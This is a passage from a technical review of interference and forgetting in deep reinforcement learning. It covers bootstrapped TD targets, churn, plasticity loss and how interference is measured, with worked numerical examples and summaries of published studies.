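The researchers tried both copied and random starting weights, so the experiment also provides evidence about plasticity. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, both versions quickly passed the plateau, so the original network could still learn. Across all games, Rainbow did somewhat better with copied weights and DQN with random ones. The DQN result could reflect some loss of plasticity, but the differences were small.

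Exploration is harder to rule out. Fedus and colleagues argue that exploration was not the obstacle, because the first agent's replay buffer already contained experience from beyond the plateau. But the second agent gets far more of that experience, since it starts every episode there and does not have to survive the early game. The researchers note that their approach resembles Go-Explore, which makes progress in difficult games by returning the agent to the edge of what it has explored and exploring further from there. Restarting therefore both removes interference and provides more data from beyond the plateau. A stricter control would give a single network the same restarts while it continued to train on the early game.

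Another experiment avoids this problem by measuring interference directly. The researchers divided each of four games into segments by score. They then trained the network on one segment at a time, keeping the target network fixed throughout, and measured the TD errors in all the segments.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, training on any of the first five segments increased the errors in all the others. In *Breakout*, training on later segments damaged earlier ones more than the reverse. In *Pong*, training on one segment usually reduced the errors everywhere. *Qbert* was similar, except that training on later segments increased the errors in the opening one. The second agent had made substantial gains in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Breakout* but not in *Pong* or *Qbert*, as one would expect if interference caused the plateaus. Four games are too few to establish that link, but when the targets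 are fixed, differences in exploration cannot explain why errors increase on other segments.

Fedus and colleagues also recorded which segments Rainbow sampled from its replay buffer in *Montezuma's Revenge*. At first it trained almost entirely on the opening segment, but later the samples swung between segments, partly because Rainbow samples transitions with large TD errors more often. Even uniform sampling can produce such shifts, because an agent that spends a long time in an unfamiliar area fills the buffer with transitions from that area. Random samples from a buffer therefore don't necessarily cover the whole game evenly.

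### When interference cuts off the data

Interference and poor exploration can also reinforce each other. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) studies how this happens in a problem small enough to analyze exactly, with two situations and two actions, where each situation rewards a different action. J₁ and J₂ are the probabilities that the agent chooses the rewarded action in the first and second situations. The policy has one weight for each situation and a shared weight that favors the same action in both. The agent adjusts its policy directly, in proportion to the reward it receives, without a value function or bootstrapping.

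Because of the shared weight, learning in one situation interferes with the other. For small steps, J₁ changes at a rate proportional to

2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

and J₂ follows the same formula with the two probabilities swapped. The first term comes from learning in the agent's own visits to that situation. The second comes from interference.

Suppose the agent starts at J₁ = 0.05 and J₂ = 0.3. The rates are then about −0.005 and 0.078, so the weaker skill gets worse while the stronger one improves. By the time J₂ is close to 1, J₁ has fallen to about 0.01. Interference has almost disappeared, but the agent chooses the rewarded action in the first situation only about once in a hundred tries. J₁ therefore increases at a rate of only about 0.0002, and overall performance plateaus for a long time.

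Suppose instead that a teacher supplies the correct action each time. The gradients for the two situations conflict just as much as before, but from the same starting point both probabilities increase, at rates of about 0.06 and 0.09. The agent now learns from the correct action even when it would have chosen the wrong one, so poor performance no longer reduces the data it needs. At J₁ = 0.01 and J₂ close to 1, this training would raise J₁ about a hundred times faster than learning from rewards, so the plateau does not mean that the weights have lost their ability to change.

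In simulations that began at low performance, about 20 percent of the agents that learned from their own choices hit an extremely flat plateau. Such plateaus largely disappeared when the two situations had separate parameters or when the agent chose its actions at random. In this problem, the plateaus therefore required both interference between the situations and data that depended on current performance. With eight situations, the agent tended to learn the later ones one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before.

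This analysis isolates a mechanism slightly different from the one that erases learned values. It harms a skill the agent has barely begun to learn, in a problem with no sequence of states. Schaul and colleagues suggested that the same dynamics might explain plateaus in games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. The restart experiments are consistent with that suggestion, but they cannot separate the effects of interference from those of the data supply.

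### The same experience in a different order

Language models trained with reinforcement learning can also forget within a single training run. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) reports that after 500 steps, a model solved 2,808 tasks, while 4,553 had been solved by at least three of the versions saved during training. Some of that difference is due to chance rather than forgetting, because a model that solves a task only some of the time may succeed in three tests and fail in the last.

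*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of order more directly. The training method has a model generate several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the problem contributes nothing to the update. So although the program draws problems at random from a fixed set, which problems change the weights depends on what the model can currently do.

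For each of six combinations of model and subject, the researchers saved the successful answers from such runs and trained two fresh copies of the original model to imitate them. One copy saw the answers in the order they were produced, and the other saw them in random order. Both saw each answer once and were trained with the same settings. To measure forgetting, they calculated the gap between the model's best success rate so far and its current rate on each test problem, then averaged these gaps.

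Forgetting was greater with the original order in all six cases. The difference was largest on programming problems, where forgetting was 12.4 percentage points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled order. The original order also produced higher peak success rates in every case, which left more room for a decline. Even so, its final success rate was lower than the shuffled order's in four of the six cases.

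This is strong evidence that order alone can cause forgetting, though the models learned to imitate answers and did not estimate values. Differences in exploration cannot explain the result, because the answers were fixed in advance. Loss of plasticity is also unlikely, because in one programming example both copies fitted new answers about equally well, but only the copy trained in the original order became worse at fitting old ones. A lack of repair cannot fully explain the result either, because similar forgetting occurred when the training data still included problems that the model always solved.

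Forgetting can also stop further learning, much as in the problem with two situations. When Shen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on puzzles in which letters stand for digits, it largely stopped improving within 150 steps. It had forgotten how to solve some of the puzzles, so it no longer produced correct answers to them for training to reinforce.

Shuffling does not remove forgetting completely. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines forgetting as how much a learner's predictions change, on average, when it trains on data generated from those predictions. Such data contain nothing new, so any average change means the learner has lost information. By this measure, networks forget even when their training examples are independent draws from a fixed source. The measure is broader than interference because the old predictions need not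 have been correct.

The same researchers applied the measure to DQN on Cartpole. Forgetting rose and fell with the size of the TD errors during training. The agent's policy, data and bootstrapped targets all change together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributes to forgetting.

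## What does learning from the network's own predictions add to the problem?

The targets in the two-state example were fixed rewards, so an update at B could only damage estimates that shared weights with B's. When an agent bootstraps, it uses its estimate for each state in the target for the state before it. Damage can then spread to states whose estimates share no weights with that of the updated state.

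### Damage to a state with its own feature

We can add a state C to the example. The agent always moves from C to A, with no reward and no discount, so C is worth 10, just as A is. C has a feature that A and B do not use, so k(B, C) and k(A, C) are both zero. The agent has already learned the correct value, v(C) = 10.

An update at B lowers v(A) from 10 to 6.8, as before, and does not change v(C). But when the agent next visits C, the TD error is 0 + 6.8 − 10 = −3.2, and with α = 0.5 the estimate for C falls to 8.4. The agent has overwritten a correct estimate, although nothing about C changed and the update at B could not affect v(C) directly.

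The damage can spread further. Suppose a state D leads to C in the same way, and also has its own feature and a correct estimate of 10. The agent now repeatedly goes from D through C to A, where it collects the reward of 10, and does not visit B again.

| Trips | v(D) | v(C) | v(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 9.2 | 9.8 |
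| 5 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.9 |

On each trip the agent updates C before it reaches A, so the update to C uses A's damaged value before the agent can repair it. The estimate for D is still correct after the first trip and is at its worst after the third and fourth, when v(A) has nearly recovered. By the fourth trip, the largest error is at D, two steps from A, the state that the update at B damaged. States further back have smaller peak errors that last longer. Without a discount, each state's errors, summed over all trips, come to the same total.

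A Monte Carlo target would avoid this, because the actual return from C is still 10. TD(λ) uses a weighted average of targets that bootstrap after one step, two steps and so on, where λ = 0 gives TD(0) and λ = 1 gives Monte Carlo. For C, the one-step target has weight 1 − λ, and all the longer ones equal the return of 10. At λ = 0.9 the target is 0.1 × 6.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.68, so v(C) falls only to 9.84.

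Eligibility traces give the same result online. The agent first lowers v(C) to 8.4. When it then collects the reward at A, the TD error is +3.2, and the trace also raises v(C) by 0.9 × 0.5 × 3.2 = 1.44. However, a high λ makes the targets noisier when rewards or transitions are random.

### Why shared errors are slow to repair

Bootstrapping can also make existing damage harder to correct. The TD error at A depends on v(A) and on the estimate for its next state, A′, and an update at B can move both. To first order, the TD error at A changes by

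−αδ(B) × [k(A, B) − γk(A′, B)]

If A and A′ are similar, the two inner products nearly cancel, and the TD error hardly changes even when both estimates move a long way.

Suppose that all the estimates in a region were correct until updates elsewhere lowered each of them by 3, and that γ = 0.9. Inside the region, each TD error is then 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3, a tenth of the real error. The TD error is the full 3 only where the agent moves from the region to states whose estimates are still correct, and the correction must spread backward from there. A Monte Carlo target would, on average, show the full error of 3 at every state in the region.

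Lyle and colleagues derive how fast errors shrink in general when values are stored in a table. Under TD learning, an error that is the same at every state shrinks at a rate proportional to 1 − γ, while one that flips sign at every step shrinks at a rate proportional to 1 + γ. At γ = 0.9, the second rate is 19 times the first. Under Monte Carlo learning, both kinds of error shrink equally fast. TD learning therefore learns sharp local differences early and the overall level late. Neural networks tend to learn in the opposite order, as Yang and colleagues' work on spectral bias showed.

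### Why neighboring states can have opposite errors

Bengio and colleagues apply the sign rule to neighboring states. The gradients at these states usually have a positive inner product, so an update at one state helps the other if their TD errors have the same sign and hurts it if the signs differ.

With fixed, smoothly varying targets, the errors at neighboring states often have the same sign. Bootstrapping makes this less likely because each estimate appears in two TD errors, with opposite signs. If v(A) is too high by 1, the TD error at A is lower by 1, while the TD error at the state before A is higher by γ. A bump in the estimates therefore pushes the values of two adjacent states in opposite directions. Each 2 in the researchers' earlier example, the sequence 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, is such a bump.

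They looked for this in practice by training networks on the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man* with different step sizes and numbers of hidden units. They measured how much the sign of the TD error varied within windows of five successive states. Networks with larger gradient inner products also tended to have more variable signs, with a correlation of 0.71, and networks with high values of both earned much less reward. A much smaller step size reduced the harm but required many more updates.

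The researchers suspect that large inner products and variable signs reinforce each other. The correlation fits this explanation, but step size or network size could also have caused both.

### What one update does to nearby states

In another experiment, Bengio and colleagues trained networks on *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Asterix* and *Seaquest*, with ten runs on each. They recorded how one update changed the squared TD error at states up to 30 steps earlier or later in the same game.

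They first used three kinds of targets that did not depend on the network being trained: the actual returns, the value estimates of an already trained agent, and one-step targets built from that agent's estimates. With all three, an update tended to reduce the errors at neighboring states, especially within about ten steps. With Q-learning's own bootstrapped targets, the reduction was less than a tenth as large and faded faster with distance, and with two of the four optimizers the errors at neighboring states rose slightly.

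The one-step targets from the trained agent are the most useful comparison. They have the same form as TD targets, a reward plus a discounted estimate, yet they gave nearly the same results as training directly on that agent's values. The problem therefore seems to come from using the network's own unfinished estimates rather than from the one-step form itself.

The researchers then varied λ on *Ms. Pac-Man*, using games recorded from an expert agent. They compared the gradient's direction at the updated state with its direction at neighboring states. The closer λ was to 1, the more similar the directions became, and the more each update reduced the errors nearby. This supports the view that bootstrapping makes successive updates less consistent with each other. But the data came from a fixed policy, and the researchers recomputed the targets only once every 10,000 updates, so the experiment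 does not show how much a higher λ would help an agent that learns from a stream of experience.

### Too little generalization, or too much?

Bengio and colleagues conclude that TD training tends to produce networks that generalize too little. This seems to contradict the account of interference given so far, in which an update changes the values of too many states.

Part of their evidence comes from a task in which an agent sees only a small window of an image, moves the window to uncover more, and then tries to classify the image. The researchers compared agents that learned values for this task with ordinary image classifiers, and measured the gap between performance on training images and on new ones. Among classifiers, smaller gradient inner products went with a smaller gap, with a correlation above 0.9. Among value-learning agents with enough training images, smaller inner products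 went with a larger gap, which suggests that these agents had memorized their training images. This negative correlation was weak when the researchers pooled all the training-set sizes.

Lyle and colleagues suggest that because TD learning favors sharp differences early, a network's first targets are jagged, and it learns to change its estimates for nearby states separately. To test the effect of jagged targets, they trained networks on rapidly varying functions and then on an ordinary value function. These networks gave poor estimates for states between the ones they had trained on. In games with randomly generated levels, they also studied an agent with separate networks for its policy and its values. The value network trained only on TD errors, and its updates were more local than the policy network's, at least early in training.

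The researchers then trained new networks to copy the outputs of trained value networks in four Atari games. When they added noise to the input, the copies chose actions more consistently than the originals did. This suggests that the original networks generalized poorly because of how they had learned, not only because of the values they ended with.

These findings are compatible with harmful overgeneralization. A network's early updates are broad and can do damage before training makes them more local. A network can also generalize too little between states that should share a value and too much across a sharp break in the value function, like the one in Mountain Car. An average over all pairs of states does not distinguish these cases.

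The Atari measurements also have two possible explanations. An update that barely changes the average error at nearby states may have small effects there, or large effects that cancel out, as in that sequence of bumps. Lyle and colleagues recorded how the predictions themselves changed, so their results are better evidence that updates become local. But Lan and colleagues found that updates in ordinary networks were still not local enough to prevent forgetting.

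### Churn

In control problems, the agent also uses its estimates to choose actions, so interference can change its policy. Churn is the change an update causes in a network's outputs for inputs outside the update's data. Churn can be helpful, harmful or irrelevant, and interference is churn that makes estimates worse.

A small amount of churn can change which action looks best when two actions have similar values. If their estimates are 5.00 and 4.98, a relative shift of 0.03 is enough. In a study of policy churn, Schaul and colleagues found that a single update to an improved version of DQN changed the highest-valued action in about 9 percent of states. When they had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change 10 percent, the median answer was 1,000. Much of the change seems to make little difference to performance. In *Pong*, about 5 percent of the actions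 still changed with each update after the agent had stopped improving.

Bootstrapping is not the main cause of this churn. Schaul and colleagues found a similar amount when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with Monte Carlo returns. Fixing the policy that generated the data did not remove it either. Churn fell substantially only when they froze most of the network, which made the value function linear in its features. They attribute churn to noisy updates combined with networks in which each update can affect every state.

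Q-learning's targets, however, can turn churn into a systematic error, because they use the highest estimate at the next state. Suppose two actions in that state are worth 10 and 9, and churn independently moves each estimate up or down by 2 with equal probability. The highest estimate is then 12 in two of the four possible cases, 11 in one and 8 in one, so it averages 10.75. The changes to each estimate average zero, but they raise the average target by 0.75. This happens because the target rises by the full 2 when the best action's estimate rises, but when that estimate falls, the other action's estimate may be higher and limit the drop.

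### The chain effect

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, describe how churn in values and churn in the policy can feed each other. Many agents keep a separate policy network, which they adjust toward the actions that the value network rates highest. The value network in turn uses the policy's next action in its targets. The cycle has three steps:

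1. Each update changes values and actions at states outside the training data.
2. The changed values alter which actions look better, and the changed actions alter the value of following the policy.
3. The agent uses these altered values and actions to compute its next update, which causes more churn.

The analysis shows that errors can accumulate in this way, but not that they must grow, since new experience also corrects them.

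Tang and Berseth's remedy, CHAIN, adds a penalty to the usual training loss. The agent draws a second batch of stored transitions, compares the network's outputs on them with those of a copy from one update earlier, and penalizes the squared difference. The penalty can apply to the value network, the policy network or both. It discourages helpful changes as well as harmful ones. It also requires stored data, so a purely streaming agent could not use it in this form.

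For value functions, the penalty helped most clearly when added to an improved DQN on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. It reduced value churn and improved both learning speed and final scores, especially in *Asterix* and *Seaquest*. In TD3 and SAC, which have separate policy networks, penalizing policy churn often helped on simulated robots, but penalizing value churn helped only slightly. Tang and Berseth suggest that the target networks in these methods already limit the effects of value churn.

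The largest improvements came from adding a penalty on PPO's policy. When PPO's networks were made four times as wide, the penalty raised the final return on three simulated walking tasks by 23 to 63 percent.

These gains do not show that the chain itself was the problem, because reducing churn can help for other reasons. Tang and Berseth also tested IQL, which learns from a fixed dataset and never uses the policy's actions to train its value networks, so changes in the policy cannot feed back into the value estimates. Each penalty still raised the average score in five of six maze tasks, though some of the gains were within the margin of error.

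Reducing churn can also do harm. In Schaul and colleagues' experiments, agents that never chose random actions still explored well in many games, because churn kept changing their preferred actions. When the researchers made the agents act on an older copy of the network, which removed most of this variation, performance sometimes fell even with random exploration. When they removed random exploration as well, performance collapsed in most games.

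### Churn and the loss of plasticity

Later work connects churn with a network's ability to learn new tasks. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, arrange the gradient inner products of all pairs of states in a matrix, N. To first order, each update changes the list of errors e as follows:

e ← e − αNSe

Here S keeps the errors of the states in the training data and sets the others to zero. The rank of N limits how many estimates the network can adjust independently. For example, if two states have identical gradients, every update moves both estimates by the same amount.

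The researchers found that as agents trained on a sequence of tasks, the rank of N fell and churn increased. They argue that the two reinforce each other. As gradients become more alike, each update disturbs more of the other estimates, and the next task becomes harder to fit. Their version of the churn penalty pushes the inner products between different states toward zero. In 24 environments with changing tasks, it improved performance and beat related methods in most cases.

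This evidence is only indirectly about forgetting, because the researchers scored agents on the current task, not on how much they retained of earlier ones. Their equation also assumes fixed, correct targets, so it describes a problem that exists without bootstrapping. A 2026 follow-up, *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning*, addresses the same loss of rank by changing the network's layers instead of adding a penalty.

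### When an update raises its own target

In the example with C, an update at C does not affect v(A), so C can inherit A's error but cannot enlarge it. In a neural network, successive states usually share weights, and an update that raises v(s) also raises v(s′), on which its target depends. Let c be the ratio k(s′, s)/k(s, s), which gives how far v(s′) moves when v(s) moves by 1. If the agent repeats the same update and the inner products stay constant, each small step multiplies the TD error by

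1 − αk(s, s)(1 − γc)

If γc is less than 1, the error shrinks to zero, and v(s) moves by δ/(1 − γc) in total, where δ is the initial TD error. This total is about nine times δ when γ = 0.99 and c = 0.9, compared with δ when c = 0.

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this feedback in Q-learning. The networks have one output per action, and all outputs use the same hidden features. Suppose action a earns a positive reward in state s, and the update raises Q(s, a). The update also raises Q(s′, a) for the next state s′, because the two states have similar features and the action uses the same output weights in both. After enough updates, a has the highest value at s′, so the target becomes r + γQ(s′, a), and each further update that raises Q(s, a) also raises its target.

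The researchers call this a "self-reinforcing trap". If the two estimates rise together, so that c = 1, they approach r/(1 − γ) rather than growing without bound. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 100, even if the agent would receive no further rewards and the correct value is 1.

This limit assumes that the agent keeps replaying one transition and never corrects Q(s′, a) from experience. An agent that learns from a stream uses each transition only once, though a run of similar rewarding transitions could have a comparable effect. Chen and colleagues also treat different actions as largely uncoupled, although an update for one action changes the shared hidden features and can change the values of the others.

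As evidence, they counted how often the action with the highest estimated value at the next state matched the action the agent had just taken in the Atari game *Alien*. With 18 actions and batches of 32 transitions, the two would match about twice per batch if they were unrelated, and the actual counts were consistently higher. However, repeating an action is often sensible, for example when moving along a corridor, so a high count does not prove that the values were inflated.

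Chen and colleagues tested this more directly by removing the feedback. For transitions with a positive reward, they did not allow the target to use the same action again. This clearly improved scores in *Alien*, but it made little difference in *Amidar*, *Bank Heist* and *Breakout*, and in some cases the agent did slightly better without the rule. They suggest that the trap matters most in games with frequent rewards. However, the rule excludes the correct action whenever repeating an action is best.

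### How this differs from divergence

If γc is greater than 1, the target rises faster than the estimate, and repeated updates make the error grow without bound. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with two states that share one weight, w, and have estimated values of w and 2w. The first state leads to the second with no reward. Here c = 2, so γc = 1.8 when γ = 0.9. If w = 10 and α = 0.1, the TD error at the first state is 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8, and the update raises w to 10.8. Each further update at the first state raises w by another 8 percent.

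Suppose the episode ends after the second state, again with no reward. An agent that follows its own policy then updates the second state too, where the TD error is −21.6 and the gradient is 2. This lowers w from 10.8 to 6.48, so over complete episodes the estimates shrink toward zero, their correct value. Off-policy data can contain the first transition much more often than the second. With seven updates at the first state for each one at the second, w grows.

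Lyle and colleagues analyze the extreme case, in which some states serve as bootstrap targets but never receive updates of their own. The more strongly updates at the trained states affect the value estimates for these other states, the greater the risk of instability.

Large inner products also contribute to forgetting, but forgetting can occur without this feedback. It occurred in the two-state example without any bootstrapping, and in the example with C and D no error exceeded the original 3.2. Monte Carlo targets would remove the feedback and the indirect damage to C and D, but the update at B would still lower v(A). On-policy learning can keep TD(0) with a linear value function from diverging, but an agent that follows its own policy can still spend long periods in one region and forget another.

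Churn blurs the boundary between on-policy and off-policy learning. Schaul and colleagues point out that when each update changes the preferred action in so many states, even data only a few updates old come from a noticeably different policy. An agent that learns from such data is already partly off-policy, although the mismatch matters less where the old and new actions are equally good.

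## How is interference measured, and do the measures agree?

Some of the studies described so far measured interference by comparing gradients, some by recording changes in predictions or TD errors, and others only by comparing scores. These measures can give different results even for a single update. The two-state example is a useful test case because we know the first update at B ruins a correct estimate for A.

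### Retention and relearning

In a retention test, the experimenter trains a learner until it has mastered some material, trains it on other material, and then tests it on the first material again. McCloskey and Cohen did this with addition facts. In the two-state example, v(A) is 10 once the agent has mastered A, and falls to 3.6 after a long stay at B.

A relearning test goes one step further. The experimenter trains the learner on the first material again and compares how long that takes with how long it took originally:

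relearning score = updates needed the first time / updates needed the second time

Suppose mastering A means getting its error down to 1 or less. With α = 0.5, an agent that starts with weights of zero needs four visits to A to master it. After the long stay at B, the agent needs only three, so its score is 4/3. As in Hetherington and Seidenberg's experiments, a score above 1 suggests that something useful remained in the weights.

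Both tests require separate training phases and a definition of mastery, but a single stream of experience provides neither. Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, therefore used the tests for image classification but not for value estimation, where they found it unclear what mastery would mean. The tests also give only one result at the end, so they do not show which updates caused the forgetting.

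The relearning score also unfairly favors optimizers that learn slowly the first time. In one of Ashley and colleagues' tasks, networks learned to tell handwritten ones from twos, then threes from fours, and then returned to the first pair. Networks trained with RMSProp, an optimizer that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, needed about 60 steps to learn the first pair and 49 to relearn it. Networks trained with plain gradient descent needed 106 and then 52. RMSProp was faster both times, but plain gradient descent has the higher score, about 2.0 against 1.2.

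### Comparing activations and gradients

Other measures compare how a network responds to two inputs, so an experimenter can use them at any point in a single task. The simplest is activation overlap, which Robert French proposed in 1991. In the version that Ashley and colleagues use, it is the average product of the outputs h of the network's n hidden units:

overlap(A, B) = (1/n) Σ hᵢ(A)hᵢ(B)

If we treat the two features in the example as hidden units, the overlap is (1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6)/2 = 0.4. Computing the overlap takes little work because it needs only a forward pass, with no gradients. For a network with one hidden layer, it equals the first part of the neural tangent kernel divided by n, so it leaves out the second part, which comes from training the hidden units.

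The gradient cosine includes both parts. It is the gradient inner product divided by the lengths of the two gradients:

cosine(A, B) = ∇v(A)·∇v(B) / (‖∇v(A)‖ ‖∇v(B)‖)

It ranges from −1 to 1, and for A and B it is 0.8. Ghiassian and colleagues averaged it over all pairs of 500 states, which takes 500 gradients and about 125,000 inner products per measurement. That is practical for a network with 50 hidden units but takes a lot of computation for a large one.

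Like the inner product, the cosine does not show whether an update helps or harms. It also does not measure the size of the change. If A's feature were 10 instead of 1, the same update at B would move v(A) ten times as far, but the cosine would stay the same. The cosine does not depend on the step size or the optimizer either.

To bring in the direction of the errors, researchers compare the gradients of the losses instead of the gradients of the values. If the loss J is half the squared error and the targets are fixed, the alignment of the two loss gradients is

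∇J(A)·∇J(B) = δ(A)δ(B)k(A, B)

This is the same as the sign rule, and it also misses harm to perfectly learned states. A's error is zero before the first update at B, so the alignment is zero, which indicates no harm, even though v(A) falls to 6.8.

The most direct approach is to make the update at B and see what happens to the error at A:

pairwise loss change = loss at A after the update − loss at A before it

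In the example, the squared error at A rises by 3.2² = 10.24. This measure reflects the step size, the optimizer and the curvature of the value function. Ashley and colleagues call it "pairwise interference", as did Liu and colleagues in 2019. Ghiassian and colleagues use the same name for the gradient cosine, so the term may refer to different quantities in different papers.

### From one update to a whole training run

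In a 2023 study, Liu and colleagues combined such changes into a single score for a training run. They used Deep Q-iteration, an algorithm almost the same as DQN except that it keeps the policy fixed for a few hundred steps at a time. Each of these periods is an iteration, and the fixed policy gives the value estimates a clear target within it.

The score has four levels. Accuracy Change is the change that one update causes in the squared expected TD error of one state–action pair. The expected TD error is the average over the rewards and next states that could follow:

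Accuracy Change = (expected TD error after)² − (expected TD error before)²

Update Interference averages this over many state–action pairs and replaces a negative average with zero:

Update Interference = max(average Accuracy Change, 0)

Iteration Interference is the average Update Interference over all updates in an iteration. The final score, Interference Across Iterations, is the average Iteration Interference over the worst tenth of iterations. The researchers chose the worst tenth because a few bad iterations can destabilize learning without changing the overall average much. If 180 iterations score 0 and 20 score 1, the overall average is only 0.1, but the final score is 1.

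In the two-state example, the first update at B raises the squared error at A by 10.24 and lowers it at B by 48. If both states count equally, the average change is −18.88, so Update Interference is zero. If A has a weight of 0.9, the average is 0.9 × 10.24 − 0.1 × 48 = 4.416. Update Interference is positive only if A has more than about 82 percent of the weight. The table shows the first three updates, and the cosine is 0.8 throughout.

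| Update at B | Change at A predicted from alignment | Actual change at A | Change at B | Update Interference, equal weights | Update Interference, A weighted 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +10.24 | −48 | 0 | 4.416 |
| 2 | +10.24 | +12.80 | −12 | 0.40 | 10.32 |
| 3 | +7.68 | +8.32 | −3 | 2.66 | 7.19 |

With equal weights, the first update scores best even though it damages A more than the third does, because its large improvement at B offsets that damage. A low Update Interference therefore means that an update did little net harm, but the value estimates at some states may still have become much worse.

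The measure therefore depends on how states are weighted. Liu and colleagues evaluated each update on transitions from a store of 1,000, which approximated a uniform sample of the agent's past experience. Rarely visited states count for little in such a sample, even if the agent must pass through them to reach the goal.

All of these measures describe single updates, and damage can depend on how successive updates combine. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) tested this in a language model. The researchers made 32 separate runs from the same starting weights, each with one update on mathematics problems followed by one on chat prompts. They recorded how much the chat update worsened the model's predictions on other mathematics problems. Two diagnostics computed at a single setting of the weights had correlations of only −0.19 and −0.22 with this damage, which could easily be chance in a sample of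 32. A third measure correlated more strongly, at 0.40, but its uncertainty interval ran from 0.05 to 0.69.

### Why squared TD errors can stand in for expected ones

An agent usually cannot compute the expected TD error, because it observes only one of the possible outcomes of an action. Liu and colleagues therefore use the squared TD errors of individual transitions. On average, these are too large by the variance of the target:

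average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of the target

These measures use only the change in squared TD error from before an update to after it, so the variance cancels out if the update does not affect it. Suppose that A's reward is random, either 0 or 20 with equal probability. The correct estimate is still 10, and at that estimate the expected TD error is zero, but the average squared TD error is 100. When the update at B lowers v(A) to 6.8, the average squared TD error becomes (6.8² + 13.2²)/2 = 110.24. The increase is 10.24, the same as with a fixed reward.

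The variance cancels exactly in a deterministic environment, where it is zero, and with a target network, which holds the bootstrapped part of the target fixed. Otherwise the method is an approximation. Suppose a state leads to one of two others with equal probability, there is no discounting, and all three states have correct estimates of 10. If an update raises one of the next states' estimates by 2 and lowers the other's by 2, the average target is still 10, so the expected TD error stays at zero, but the average squared TD error rises from 0 to 4. Liu and colleagues expect such effects to be small, particularly after averaging over many states.

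Measurements from individual transitions are also noisy. Because A's reward is random, the fall in v(A) raises the squared TD error by 74.24 if the reward is 20 and lowers it by 53.76 if the reward is 0. Only the average change over many transitions comes close to 10.24. The method still takes less computation than gradient alignment because it needs no gradients.

A larger problem is that the TD error, even when computed exactly, can be small where the value estimates are far off. In the earlier example where every estimate in a region fell by 3, the squared value error rises by 9 at each state, but the squared TD error inside the region rises by only 0.09. Liu and colleagues defend TD errors because reducing them is the agent's objective and because they place an upper limit on the value errors. But that limit is loose when the discount γ is close to 1, because the largest value error can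 be up to 1/(1 − γ) times the largest expected TD error, or 100 times at their discount of 0.99.

### Does measured interference go with worse performance?

Liu and colleagues tested their score on Cartpole and Acrobot. They varied the size of the replay buffer (1,000 to 10,000 transitions), the length of an iteration (100 to 400 steps) and the width of the network (two hidden layers of 64 to 512 units each). Ten runs of each combination gave 360 agents with target networks and 360 without. Each agent trained for 400 iterations, and they scored the last 200.

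They compared interference with degradation, their term for the gap between an agent's best performance so far and its current performance. They estimated performance from 50 test episodes per iteration and again averaged the worst tenth. Degradation alone would be a poor measure of interference, because value estimates can become less accurate without immediately changing what the agent does.

Among agents with target networks, those with more interference also had much more degradation. Most agents without target networks were unstable, and many had the maximum possible degradation. The score is not very informative for such agents, because an agent can't forget much if it has learned almost nothing.

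In a second test, the researchers trained agents with IQL on a fixed dataset, so every agent had some learned performance to lose when it began learning online. The agents then continued learning online in four environments, including Mountain Car. Interference and degradation were again correlated, although several agents had far more interference than the rest.

These correlations support the measure but do not show that interference caused the drops in performance, since a setting such as network width could raise both. Measured degradation is also biased upward, because the best of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. Liu and colleagues conclude from the scatter of the results that other factors contributed to the degradation. Because the policy was fixed within each iteration, the study does not show how well the measure works for ordinary DQN, where the policy can change at every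 step.

### Target networks

In this study, agents with target networks had less interference and less degradation in both environments. But the interference scores are not fully comparable, because errors are measured against frozen targets for agents with target networks and against moving targets for those without. For example, if an update lowers value estimates equally across a region, errors measured against moving targets barely change, while those measured against frozen targets reflect the full drop. If an update pushes neighboring estimates in opposite directions, moving targets can make the measured error larger. Degradation does not have this problem, so it is better evidence that target networks helped.

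An earlier study by some of the same researchers reached a different result. Liu, White and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning*, measured how much each update lowered the true value of the agent's policy:

expected interference = true value of the policy before the update − true value after it

By this measure, target networks reduced interference in a two-room environment but increased it in Cartpole, so their benefit evidently depends on the setup. The 2020 agents could change their policy after every update, and most had smaller replay buffers, so the studies differ in more than the measure.

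Measuring interference by the drop in a policy's true value requires a simulator and many test episodes after each update. This measure also misses any change in the estimates that leaves the agent's actions the same. In the two-state example there are no actions to choose, so the measure would be zero however wrong v(A) became. Its correlation with unstable performance is also partly built in, because the measure is itself a drop in performance.

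The 2020 study also tested changes in squared TD error as a substitute that takes less computation. The two measures were strongly correlated in Cartpole and somewhat less clearly so in the two-room environment, but they did not always rank updates in the same order. The researchers updated a network's last layer and its internal layers separately and averaged the worst tenth of the results for each. In an ordinary network, both measures showed several times more interference from the last layer. In a network trained to have sparse features, the last layer scored higher than the internal layers on the true measure, 5.1 against 3.5, but lower on the substitute, 0.08 against 0.12.

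### Do wider networks interfere less?

Studies also disagree about the effect of network size:

| Measure | Networks | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | One hidden layer, 5 to 75 units | Generally less interference |
| Gradient inner product | Convolutional networks of varying width and depth | Less interference |
| Change in squared TD error | Two hidden layers, 64 to 512 units each | More interference |
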